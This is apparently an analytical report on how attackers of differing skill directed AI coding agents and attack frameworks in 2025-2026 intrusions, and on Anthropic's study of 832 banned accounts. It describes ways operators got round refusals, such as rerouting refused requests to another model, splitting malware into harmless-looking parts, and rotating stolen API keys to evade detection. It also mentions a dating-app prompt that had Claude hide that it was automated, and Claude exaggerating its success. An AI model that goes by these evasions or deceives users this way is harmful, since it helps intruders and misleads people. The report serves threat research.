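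In that one episode, the operator was close to a novice and seems to have contributed a broad request to gather information about the network. But the evidence of low skill is weak for the campaign as a whole. The operator had probably broken into networks before, though it's unclear whether they could have programmed their own tools. Most of the 1,088 prompts are therefore better evidence of how a fairly competent intruder manages an agent than of how a beginner does. The intruder described in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) may be closer to a beginner.

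### Denials, and a company with something to sell

Several of the supposed victims denied being breached. The tax authority told reporters that it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorized access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said the attack affected only federal networks.

The water utility said that it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, which does not rule out the break-in that Dragos dates to January 2026. The tax authority's denial is also compatible with a breach, because an intruder using stolen passwords can look like an employee in access logs, and this one was trying to remove traces. Jalisco's denial directly contradicts Gambit's account. According to SOCRadar's summary, the attacker controlled the system that ran the state's servers and took the records of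 50,000 patients.

The reported number of victims also varies. In February, Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* gave Gambit's count as ten government agencies and a financial institution. By April, Gambit's count was nine organizations. Trend Micro counted six government bodies, but only for the nine days from December 27 to January 4. The totals also combine very different outcomes. The attacker took whole databases from the tax authority, while SOCRadar lists only a break-in to an email server at Mexico City's health department.

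Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the 195 million taxpayer records can't all belong to different living people. The database presumably includes companies, people who have died and duplicates.

Gambit had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. It sells security products, and it announced $61 million in funding on the day it disclosed the breach, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The security company CovertSwarm's *Claude Jailbroken To Attack Mexican Government Agencies* criticized the February announcement for imprecise wording and for not separating attacks the AI planned from ones it carried out. The April report partly addressed this by counting the commands Claude ran, although a command can run and achieve nothing.

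Other companies' findings are strong evidence that the campaign Gambit reported was real. Trend Micro came across a server in its own investigation. Dragos's findings are less independent, because it was working with Gambit and on Gambit's material. Anthropic's confirmation is probably the most persuasive, since the company had little to gain from admitting that someone had got past Claude's safeguards. The amount of data taken from each agency remains uncertain, and the evidence for it still comes mostly from the attacker's own files.

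Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that it uses examples of such misuse to improve Claude, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

OpenAI banned the operator's accounts too, but said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1, though OpenAI may have meant only openly malicious requests. A request to describe what a server does and which programs it runs looks like ordinary system administration, and a model given one such request at a time would have had little reason to refuse.

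## Criminals and a hacktivist who gave agents broad goals in 2026

The person behind the Mexican breach sent Claude Code about one message for every five commands it ran, and interrupted when it went in the wrong direction. By contrast, Anthropic's September 2026 report described intruders who named a goal and let their agents work out how to reach it. The agents sometimes attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

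In neither of the two main cases, one involving data thieves and the other a lone political activist, was the operator clearly a novice. Giving an agent a broad goal ought to suit low-skill operators, though, because someone who can't plan an attack can still say what they want from it.

### Thieves who started with a working password

Anthropic tracks the thieves as GTG-50014 and suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. The thieves used different tools and routines, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same operation.

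Most of their break-ins began with stolen or leaked login details, which they collected in bulk and tested before use. The data thief who searched 1.8 million Android apps was one of these affiliates. The thief ran the search on ten rented computers, and any passwords or keys that worked went straight to a Telegram group, sorted by source.

Anthropic says the next stage often resembled "vibe hacking," its label for the 2025 extortion campaign. The operator gave the agent a general goal, such as using one organization's login details or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agent then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarized its findings, and repeated these steps until the task was complete.

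Anthropic adds that very often the operator "may not directly understand" each victim's systems or how to find the valuable information in them. This is a cautious inference, and it concerns the operator's knowledge of particular victims more than of hacking in general. An expert who has just entered an unfamiliar company's network doesn't understand it either, and might let an agent explore it because that is faster.

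The goals could probably be this broad because the agent already had a working password and mostly had to look around and copy things. A tester who gave an agent an equally short request but no password would be setting a much harder task.

One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, agents did nearly all of this work, although the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much work they did, since one database may have held them all. In another break-in, the intruders started with a single stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

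Anthropic published none of the thieves' messages, even in simulated form, and the two example goals are its own paraphrases. It also doesn't say how long the requests were or how many the thieves sent per victim. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that the thieves delegated whole tasks, but it provides almost no evidence of how they worded their requests.

The evidence about the thieves' skill is mixed. One had Claude help them understand a software company's developer tools, which could suggest inexperience. The same person claimed that two companies they had broken into and extorted had paid them $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws. Companies normally pay only for valid reports, so if the claim is true, this person could find real flaws or had an agent that could.

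ShinyHunters was also successful before the period that Anthropic covered. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) relays the group's claim to have stolen data from 760 companies. The group's methods over the previous year had included deceiving people and using malicious apps. In *Trinity of Chaos*, an account of the wider alliance that includes ShinyHunters, the security company Resecurity calls the techniques well organized but "not particularly sophisticated." This history suggests experience in crime more than programming ability, but these operators are only suspected affiliates. The evidence that they had low skill is weak, and there is little evidence of high technical skill.

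### A hacktivist with 42 targets

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for political reasons) attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic, which tracks the attacker as GTG-50029, counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist got into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors.

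The hacktivist used a framework to manage a team of agents that examined targets before and after gaining access, reviewed code, and checked findings from different AI models. Some assignments were narrower than a general goal. For instance, the hacktivist had the agents repeatedly query one exposed search function on a platform for managing political campaigns, and they extracted about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

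The hacktivist also used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The attack worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic doesn't say whether the hacktivist or Claude noticed the flaw, so it's unclear whether the hacktivist had the skill to find it or only had to see its value after Claude pointed it out.

The most elaborate product was a search engine that let users search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. The hacktivist loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data, some from these break-ins and some from older leaks, and published the results on the dark web. Anthropic stresses that one person built the entire platform. That is good evidence that one person with Claude can do the work of a small software team, but it doesn't show that this person couldn't program.

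For a month, the campaign ran entirely on other people's AI accounts. The hacktivist built a scanner that found exposed API keys, which let software send requests at the owner's expense, and rotated among them to blend in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic says that access to an exposed key "removes the barrier to entry." A stolen key removes the cost of the service and the need to register, but the person using it still needs to know what to do with it. Because use is free, the operator also has no financial reason to stop an agent that keeps failing.

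Anthropic introduces this case by saying that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, a term for capable intruders who stay in a victim's network for a long time. It gives no evidence that this hacktivist was low-level before using AI. The hacktivist had agents check other models' findings, which suggests an awareness that models make mistakes, and hid among legitimate traffic, which suggests some understanding of how AI companies detect abuse. Claude could have proposed both ideas. Still, the evidence of low skill is very weak, probably weaker than for any other lone operator discussed so far whom an AI company has cited as an example of lowered barriers.

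### Which decisions people kept

Anthropic says people still chose the targets, decided how to make money from what the agents found, and reviewed the results. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarizes the change as humans often becoming overseers instead of hands-on operators.

The hacktivist clearly chose whom to attack, since the victims had politics in common. The thief who searched apps chose where to search but had less choice of victims. Most of the confirmed victims were breached with leaked keys, so who was robbed depended largely on what the search found.

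A novice could make all of these decisions, although perhaps not well. They would need little technical knowledge to see that a database of payment cards is worth money. Checking an agent's claim to have broken in is harder, particularly because Claude has exaggerated its success before, but an operator can check a password by trying it. A Russian-speaking thief in the same report, GTG-50020, used software that re-tested each finding before adding it to a summary.

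That thief is also the report's clearest example of persistence. After one attack on an AI vendor succeeded, the thief repeated it against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. The thief also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The thief had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms, so this case isn't evidence of how a beginner reacts to failure.

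Anthropic says much less about the other operators' failures. It doesn't explain what happened with the 28 or so targets that the hacktivist apparently didn't get into. Because the operators' agents kept going until a task was complete, a log of an operator's messages could contain no reaction to failure, even if hundreds of commands had failed.

Misusers could also do serious damage without giving up control. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the worst cases in its report.

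### Instructions that come with the software

Some operators used instructions that other people had written. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist and others used free attack frameworks such as PentAGI.

VXControl's project page, *PentAGI*, describes the framework as a tool for security professionals, researchers and enthusiasts. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, the user gives a goal to a coordinating agent, which directs one agent to gather information, another to plan the attack and a third to run commands. The framework also stores what worked so that the agents can reuse it.

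Another framework leaves the user even less to do. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes a program that points Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at a target and takes the agent through fixed stages with no person involved. Academic researchers built the first version and presented it at a security conference in 2024.

A novice who downloads one of these programs gets a method that experts designed. If the novice and a professional type the same short goal into PentAGI, the agents start from the same instructions and will probably do similar things. The two people are more likely to differ in which target they choose, how they set up the program, and what they do when it gets stuck.

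PentAGI also has two optional features that can help with getting stuck. A planner divides a job into three to seven steps before the agents start, and a "mentor" suggests another approach when an agent keeps repeating itself. In VXControl's tests with a fairly small model, using both doubled the quality of the results but took two to three times as long. Both are off by default, so a novice who doesn't know to turn them on won't benefit. The framework also limits how many actions each agent can take, so its developers partly decide how long an attack persists.

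Inherited instructions don't guarantee success. The FortiGate operator failed against well-defended networks even though one of the operator's servers had been running a comparable platform. However, nobody has shown how much of the campaign relied on that platform.

These frameworks make an operator's wording less important than it would be in a chat. To judge what a low-skill operator could achieve, a researcher needs to know which framework the operator used and how they configured it, as well as what they typed. Anthropic names PentAGI as an example of what such operators used, but it doesn't give these details for the hacktivist or say which parts of the hacktivist's system came from a public framework and which were new.

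### The Russian operator who edited saved skills

Claude Code users can save instructions for a particular kind of task as a "skill," which the agent loads when needed. Anthropic found that editing these skills was the main job of the human operator in GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware.

The group's agents researched and registered website addresses, set up computers to send phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims. When part of this process needed improvement, the operator changed the skill behind that part. This is a form of iteration, but unlike asking a chatbot to fix a piece of code, a single edit changes what the agents do in every later run.

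Editing a skill well is better evidence of expertise than setting a broad goal, because the operator has to work out which instruction caused a bad result. It isn't proof, since the operator could describe the problem to Claude and have it write the correction. Other evidence also suggests that this group had expertise. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has connected to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and the group targeted more than 20 organizations, including government ministries and drone makers.

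A novice with a downloaded framework could look much like this operator for a while, because both would send few messages while their agents followed detailed instructions written earlier. The difference should appear when the instructions stop working, because the Russian operator could repair them, while the novice might have to wait for someone else to release a new version.

How much work misusers hand to an agent doesn't indicate how skilled they are. Anthropic places the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist at the most autonomous end of its scale. It puts the Russian group's hands-on attacks in the middle because a person chose each target, although some of the group's routine theft ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

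### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic answers no, citing the hacktivist, the financially motivated thieves and the Russian espionage operator. Each ran a campaign against many victims that Anthropic believes would have required "many skilled operators and specialist knowledge" a year earlier.

These examples are much stronger evidence that a small number of people did a lot than that those people were unskilled. The Russian operator was presumably an expert, and nothing published shows that the hacktivist wasn't one. Anthropic introduces the ShinyHunters section as about "advanced threat actors," which fits poorly with the claim that their success shows attackers no longer need to be sophisticated.

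"Sophisticated attacker" can mean an organization with money and a staff of specialists, or it can mean someone who understands hacking. Anthropic's cases suggest that such an organization is no longer necessary, since one person attacked 42 targets, but they provide little evidence about whether an attacker still needs to understand hacking. Anthropic seems to intend both meanings, since it says that AI has closed a gap in "labor and tooling" and that greater autonomy lowers the skill a campaign requires.

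Even the claim about labor depends on a comparison that nobody can check, because Anthropic doesn't describe similar campaigns from before AI agents. ShinyHunters' claim of 760 victims by September 2025 suggests that a well-organized group could already steal data on a large scale. The scale and speed that an individual can now achieve seem new.

News coverage tended to favor the stronger reading. An Associated Press story, WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* (2026) inferred that a person with limited expertise could probably carry out such operations using public frameworks. That may well be right, but none of the hacking cases clearly involves such a person. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns,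 Anthropic report finds* (2026) made the narrower claim that state hackers had lost their skill advantage over lone criminals, some of whom are very capable. The heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones" in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) probably fits the evidence best.

Anthropic also says that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This claim is easier to accept, but it weakens the argument that the attackers were unskilled, because it means we can't tell from the hacktivist's tools whether their owner was an expert or a beginner. Biographical details like those reported for the Chinese undergraduates would help, though the undergraduates' details indicated that they had training.

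None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so they also can't show how much skill an operator would need with those models.

### The fraud and biology cases

None of Anthropic's fraud or biology cases clearly involves an amateur. The only fraud case involves a China-based app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people. In two weeks, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as 4,700 of these characters, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them.

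The studio gave Claude the same prompt for every conversation. Claude was never to reveal that it was automated, and it had to deflect requests for video calls and move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Anthropic says the prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app. The studio was not unskilled, since it could build 20 apps and disguise them from app store reviewers.

The least technical people in the scheme were probably the gig workers the studio hired to make video calls and seem authentic. To send a message, a worker tapped one of three replies that another company's AI model suggested, so they didn't have to write any instructions for that part of the job.

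The five biology cases all involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Its choice of cases partly explains why none of them are novices. Anthropic believes that people who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, and says it reported interactions whose purpose was harder to see. Jacob Klein told The New York Times, as quoted by The Next Web, that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way."

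The scientists' instructions varied widely. One had Claude draft an entire grant application, including the main hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. Another exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models over several weeks. The first scientist delegated about as much as the hackers did, which is another reason not to treat a broad request as a sign of ignorance.

One group of researchers used Claude through an unauthorized platform, which its developers had programmed to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The researchers may therefore not have had to react to refusals at all, and could have received answers without knowing that Claude would have declined.

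The clearest example of a missing skill in the report is a Chinese-speaking operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria but, according to Anthropic, knew no Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also told Claude to act as an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary. The operator knew what they couldn't judge and asked for a second opinion. Someone who doesn't understand code could do the same. But the second opinion also came from Claude, so the operator still had no independent way to tell whether it was right.

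## What 832 banned accounts show about skill

The people in Anthropic's published cases may not resemble the others it bans. The best available check is a study Anthropic published in June 2026, in which Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They found only a weak link between how skilled the person behind an account seemed and how risky the account was. They concluded that what separates high-risk attackers from the rest is "no longer technical skill but orchestration," meaning how well they get an AI to chain the stages of an attack.

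The data don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. The study shows only that one measure of skill poorly predicts one measure of risk, and both measures have problems.

### Turning conversations into a list of techniques

The team matched the attack methods in its account summaries to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior that the research organization MITRE started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for doing something, such as getting passwords, and a technique as a way of doing it. Sub-techniques are more specific techniques. Security teams at many companies use the same catalog, so they can compare what they see.

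The team recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the version of the catalog it used. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues complained that the catalog had no entries for some of the behavior that worried them most, such as an agent choosing its own next target. MITRE has since begun to fill this gap. Its *Updates* (2026) list AI-enabled techniques among the October additions, along with an entry for the Mexican government breach.

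### Why the risk score adds

Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components. Guru and colleagues call the first "threat." It is worth up to 35 points and covers how clear the person's bad intent was, how technically sophisticated they seemed, what other intelligence existed about them, and how they tried to avoid detection. "Vulnerability," also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the interface was, with coding agents and the API getting the most interface points. "Impact," worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences.

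Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components because they estimate whether an attack will succeed, and an attack fails if any necessary component is missing. Anthropic instead wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, including those where one component was absent or unclear. An account that scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact gets 60 if the scores are added but zero if they are multiplied.

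The study gives two examples of people whom multiplication would miss. One is a malware developer with no known victims. The other is an inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent.

Addition makes sense for that purpose, but it limits what the score can show about novices. According to the study, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will work. The British ransomware seller, who had no known buyers or victims, could have scored fairly high. A low-skill operator can therefore get a high score, which reflects Anthropic's concern, without having hurt anyone.

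### What people used Claude for

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. About two thirds of accounts developed malware, the most common activity. Nearly as many, 64.7%, used Claude to disguise files or code so that security software wouldn't recognize them. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

Like most of these accounts, the novice and the ransomware seller made malware. The FortiGate and Mexican operators used AI inside their victims' networks, which was much rarer. Researchers who study only the famous break-ins will get an unrepresentative picture of what people ask for, although those break-ins probably did more damage than most of the malware.

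The figure for Claude Code may be too high for misusers in general, because a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands leaves far more of the detail the team needed than a chatbot conversation with three questions does.

Accounts that used only chat, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is slightly surprising because the score gives chat fewer points by design. Either the difference in points is small or the chat-only accounts scored higher on other factors, perhaps because their misuse had to be fairly serious for them to be included in the dataset.

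### Sixteen techniques against twenty

The most quoted finding about skill is that the least skilled people averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors* called this "not an enormous difference."

The press reported the figure accurately, but it appears only in Anthropic's short summary of the study, not in the full report. The full report gives the median of 16 for all accounts and a weak correlation (0.27) between the number of techniques and the risk score, which is a different comparison. Readers can't check the figure because neither version gives the number of accounts in the least and most skilled groups, the cutoffs the team used, or the variation within each group.

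If the figure is right, the most skilled group used only about 25% more techniques. Even that modest gap is less informative than it could be, because the number of techniques isn't a good sign of ability. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. But one piece of malware that hides itself, collects files and sends them to its owner involves several techniques, and a coding agent can write it in response to one request.

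Most of the techniques were also very well known. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches, analyzed a slightly earlier version of the same data, with 793 accounts. For each technique people asked Claude about, Verizon counted the hacking tools and malicious programs already known to use it, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques had one known program or none. Before AI existed, someone with no skill could have downloaded a program for most of these techniques, but they might not have been able to adapt it to a new victim.

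An expert's advantage probably lies in choosing the right technique and getting it to work, and counting techniques measures neither. The FortiGate operator might have looked as capable as a professional by this measure, because a technique that failed against a patched system would still be counted.

### The correlation between skill and risk

The study's main statistical evidence is a correlation of 0.28 between assessed skill and the rest of the risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The team first removed the skill component from the score to avoid partly correlating skill with itself. Differences in assessed skill account for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

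People whom Anthropic judged more skilled tended to score higher on everything else. The relationship is weak, but with 832 accounts it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The team also reports that removing skill from the score barely changed the accounts' ranking and left the top six in the same order. This is limited evidence about skill, because skill was one of four parts of a component worth 35 points out of 100, so removing it could hardly have changed the ranking much.

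The larger problem is how the study measured skill. Claude graded each person from their prompts and use of tools, considering the expertise required, the operator's skill, whether the tools were custom-made, and the depth of their capabilities. At least two of those criteria describe the work more than the person. If a novice gets Claude Code to write custom malware, the novice's grade may go up because the malware is custom. An expert who uses Claude only for routine tasks could get a low grade. The study mentions no check of the grades against anything outside the conversations, such as a person's job history or what they could do unaided. The grades are therefore weak evidence that any particular account belonged to a low-skill operator.

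Random errors in the grades would make the correlation look smaller than it is. For instance, if only half the variation in the grades reflected real differences in skill, the true correlation would be about 0.4. Even a correlation that size would leave most of the variation in risk unexplained.

Some of the errors probably raised the correlation instead. Claude graded skill from the same activity that determined much of the rest of the score, so an account full of impressive-looking attacks should have scored high on both. The correlation was still only 0.28, which is the best reason to take Anthropic's interpretation seriously.

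"Skill" also covers several things that may matter differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on assessing the risks of AI models before release, separates technical sophistication from prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Someone with little knowledge and six free months might produce much the same conversations as an expert with a free weekend, and a single grade wouldn't distinguish the two.

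Even a perfect measure of skill might correlate only weakly with this score. Guru and colleagues treat the score as a guide to how much uplift a person gets, but it also includes intent and impact, and skill could affect uplift and impact in opposite directions. A novice may gain more from AI than an expert does, while the expert still causes more harm with it. These effects would partly cancel out in the combined score, so we couldn't tell from a weak correlation whether skill had no effect or opposing effects.

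### From 33% to 56% in a year

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study period to 56.1% in the second half. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the increase. If Anthropic got better at catching people who were attacking live networks, the share of risky accounts would rise even if the people misusing Claude hadn't changed.

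They also think the change is partly real, because more people asked for help inside networks they had already entered. Finding user accounts on a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

These changes seem too small to explain the jump. The study calls the shift in techniques subtle and reports that the general pattern, with more AI use in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones, stayed stable all year. Other components of the score may have risen. Claude's models improved during the year, which could have raised the points for what the model could contribute, and a shift from chat to Claude Code would also have added points. The study doesn't break down the increase by component, so it's unclear how much of it reflects any change in the attackers.

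"Medium or higher" also sounds more alarming than it should, because nearly all of these accounts were medium. In Verizon's version of the data, fewer than 1% of accounts, or seven at most, were high or critical. If many accounts scored just below medium, a rise of a few points could have moved a lot of them into it.

Guru and colleagues say that the population moved toward riskier activity without needing to become more skilled. They don't publish a comparison of skill grades between the two halves of the year, which would test this. They do say that more "low- and mid-skill actors" were using models in live operations, but they don't give a number. Help Net Security put low-skill hackers in the headline of its story about the study, though it reported no statistics comparing skilled and unskilled people.

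### Who is missing from the 832

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic doesn't say how many did, so the 832 are an unknown fraction of the accounts banned for hacking.

The study selected accounts with plenty of detail, which probably made novices and experts look more alike. This left out novices who gave up early and kept those who persisted and got a lot out of Claude. A careful expert might also spread one project across many accounts, as the Russian speaker behind ScopeCreep did with ChatGPT. Each account would then show only a few techniques or have too little detail to be included. Because the study treats each account as a separate actor, it would not show that one person was behind them all.

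### Is orchestration the new dividing line?

The evidence for the second half of the conclusion comes mostly from one case. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolding the group built, which connected Claude Code to free hacking tools and let it carry out most of an attack by itself.

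That is a good argument against judging attackers by the number of techniques they use, but a poor one against judging them by skill, because a state-sponsored group that builds its own attack system is presumably skilled. A novice could download a framework instead of building one, but the study has no example of a novice who did this and scored near the top. The study's warning that older ways of assessing attackers will fail "when low-skill actors can build, command, and operate expert-level harnesses" is a prediction.

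Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this gap may come from the study's scoring method, which gives such techniques the most weight. The study doesn't report how many of the 54 accounts belonged to people with low skill grades. If a third of them did, that would be much better evidence for Anthropic's view than the correlation is.

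### The same entry for very different requests

These statistics don't show how anyone phrased a request. An expert's precise request for help hiding malware and a beginner's vague one could both appear in the catalog under the same technique. Verizon also notes that the data combines people who had Claude write code for an attack with people who had it carry out the attack. Those are very different behaviors for anyone writing realistic test prompts.

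The catalog has a more detailed level, called procedures, which describes how an attacker carried out a technique on the victim's computer, so a procedure would be identical whether the operator typed one sentence to Claude or argued with it for an hour.

Anthropic could publish more about this without helping criminals. For each level of assessed skill, it could report how many messages people sent, how long the messages were, how often Claude refused, and how often people corrected its work. Those figures would show whether the people Claude graded as unskilled wrote different prompts, without revealing any wording that others could copy.

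## How the operators' instructions compare

Investigators saw much more of some operators than of others, so any comparison has to include the quality of the evidence. In the table, "not reported" means that nobody has published the detail, not that nothing happened. The low-skill ratings are judgments based on each case's published details, and the companies that reported the cases might disagree with some of the ratings.

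| Operator | Evidence about prompts | Evidence of low skill | Unit of request | Who supplied the method | Standing context | After a technical failure | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a malware builder | Analysts' description | Fairly weak | Components | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| British ransomware seller | Analysts' description | Fairly weak | Components and repairs | Seller or Claude, unclear | Not reported | Apparently came back for repairs | Apparently carried on after many refusals |
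| North Korean remote workers | Simulated messages | Moderately good for some, weak for the group | Questions and small tasks | Mostly Claude | None shown | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Code extortionist | Simulated excerpts | Weak | Goals, some narrower tasks | Claude and an instruction file of unknown authorship | Instruction file with a pretext | Claude tried new methods; operator's part unclear | Not reported |
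| FortiGate operator | Operator's files, one paraphrased request | Moderately good | Whole plans | AI models, perhaps a public framework | Saved settings and a custom program | Moved to easier targets; sometimes asked a second model | Not reported |
| Mexican government intruder | Log of 1,088 prompts, published mostly in summary | Weak | Mostly specific tasks | Operator, Claude and a reference document | Reference document, notes on each victim | Corrected Claude, tried other routes | Dropped some methods, often kept the target |
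| ShinyHunters affiliates | Analysts' description | Weak | Goals | Mostly the agents | Not reported | Agents kept going until the task was complete | Not reported |
| Hacktivist | Analysts' description | Very weak | Goals and some narrow assignments | Hacktivist or agents, unclear | Agent framework | Not reported | Not reported |

The evidence of low skill is moderately good only for the North Korean workers and the FortiGate operator. Anthropic wrote the workers' published messages itself, and AWS paraphrased the one FortiGate request it described. The only real log comes from the Mexican intruder, who had probably broken into networks before. Any claim about how novices write prompts is therefore tentative, because the best evidence of wording and the best evidence of low skill come from different people.

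The requests were also broader in the 2026 break-ins than in the 2025 malware cases. AI agents improved a lot over that time, and someone with a better agent can ask for more in one message, so the difference may have nothing to do with who the operators were.

### A comparison group of security workers

A habit that seems typical of novices may be common among everyone who uses AI for hacking, including people who have permission to hack. The largest published comparison group is the users of CAI, a free AI agent for security work from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 session logs from March 2025 to May 2026, containing about 26 million prompts and coming from 16,768 internet addresses in 123 countries.

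CAI sends the company a log of every session, including failed steps, unless the user turns this off. The users include penetration testers, people who report flaws for rewards, and capture-the-flag players, who break into practice systems to find a hidden string of text. Nobody measured how skilled they were. About 30% of the logs have no identifiable user, and Mayoral-Vilches says these typically came from lab machines and automated tests.

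Automatic rules labeled 36.4% of the prompts as offensive and 20.1% as showing attacker intent, with some overlap. These labels can't separate criminals from authorized testers, who ask for many of the same things. Some of the dataset's other counts also look unreliable. For example, the most-mentioned tool has a two-letter name that also occurs inside ordinary words such as "once," and its longer name appears far less often.

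Mayoral-Vilches also describes a session whose user openly stated a criminal purpose. Over about an hour and a half, the user directed attacks on one web application, from looking for weaknesses to keeping access. The prompts referred to stolen keys and unauthorized transfers of money. Mayoral-Vilches treats this as evidence that AI makes criminals more capable, but reconstructs the attack from the prompts and doesn't report whether any of it worked. The requests also jump between technologies that a single application would be unlikely to combine, so the user could have been going through a list of harmful requests to see which a model would refuse.

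In another session, someone, apparently a vigilante, told the agent to attack a site that hosted illegal trade. These two sessions out of 230,935 show that some people state such purposes plainly, but they don't show how many people do.

### Short prompts and vague prompts

The idea that novices write short, vague prompts comes mainly from the case of the North Korean workers. In an article about a "newbie hacker", Fadilpašić also calls the hacker's prompts vague. But a short prompt isn't necessarily vague, and vagueness is much more closely related to skill than length is.

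Short prompts are normal among CAI's users. Their median prompt was 75 characters, or about a dozen words. The mean was 625 because a few people pasted in very long texts. The mean also rose over the 14 months as users supplied more background, while the weekly median stayed between 50 and 140 characters. The four short North Korean messages examined earlier have 21 to 45 characters, which is below the median, but not far below it. Their length also depends on what Anthropic chose to publish.

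The CAI figures probably overstate how briefly people write. Two stock phrases about resuming earlier work each appear roughly 2.5 million times, which suggests that software sent many of the prompts containing them. Skilled people still have good reason to be brief with a coding agent. A programmer can use five words to ask it to fix a failing test because the agent can open the files, run the test and read the error. CAI users who pasted in passwords and keys usually added only a short instruction, such as "continue from the failed run".

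A prompt is vague when what the writer wants is unclear even from everything else the model has access to. Published excerpts rarely include the earlier messages, so they can make prompts look vaguer than they were.

Some experts write short but specific prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) printed two prompts that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, had built into its malware. Each is a few lines long and in slightly awkward English, but specifies what to collect, where to put it and what form the answer should take.

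The FortiGate operator, one of the two best candidates for a low-skill operator, wrote or assembled a prompt with nearly everything the model needed. The North Korean workers' simulated requests about résumés were also fairly detailed. A detailed prompt isn't strong evidence of skill, because a model may have written it. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news story about Google's findings, describes Iranian propagandists who had language models write technical prompts for image generators, with details such as studio lighting and skin texture.

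Short prompts therefore indicate almost nothing about skill. Vague prompts may indicate that the writer doesn't know which details matter for a task, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from one case, the North Korean workers' simulated messages.

### Outcomes and methods

Another plausible rule is that novices ask for an outcome, while experts ask for a method. The FortiGate operator fits this rule, since they asked for a complete plan and apparently didn't suggest a method. So does the Russian-speaking malware developer, who asked ChatGPT for harmless-looking parts after it refused to write whole malicious programs.

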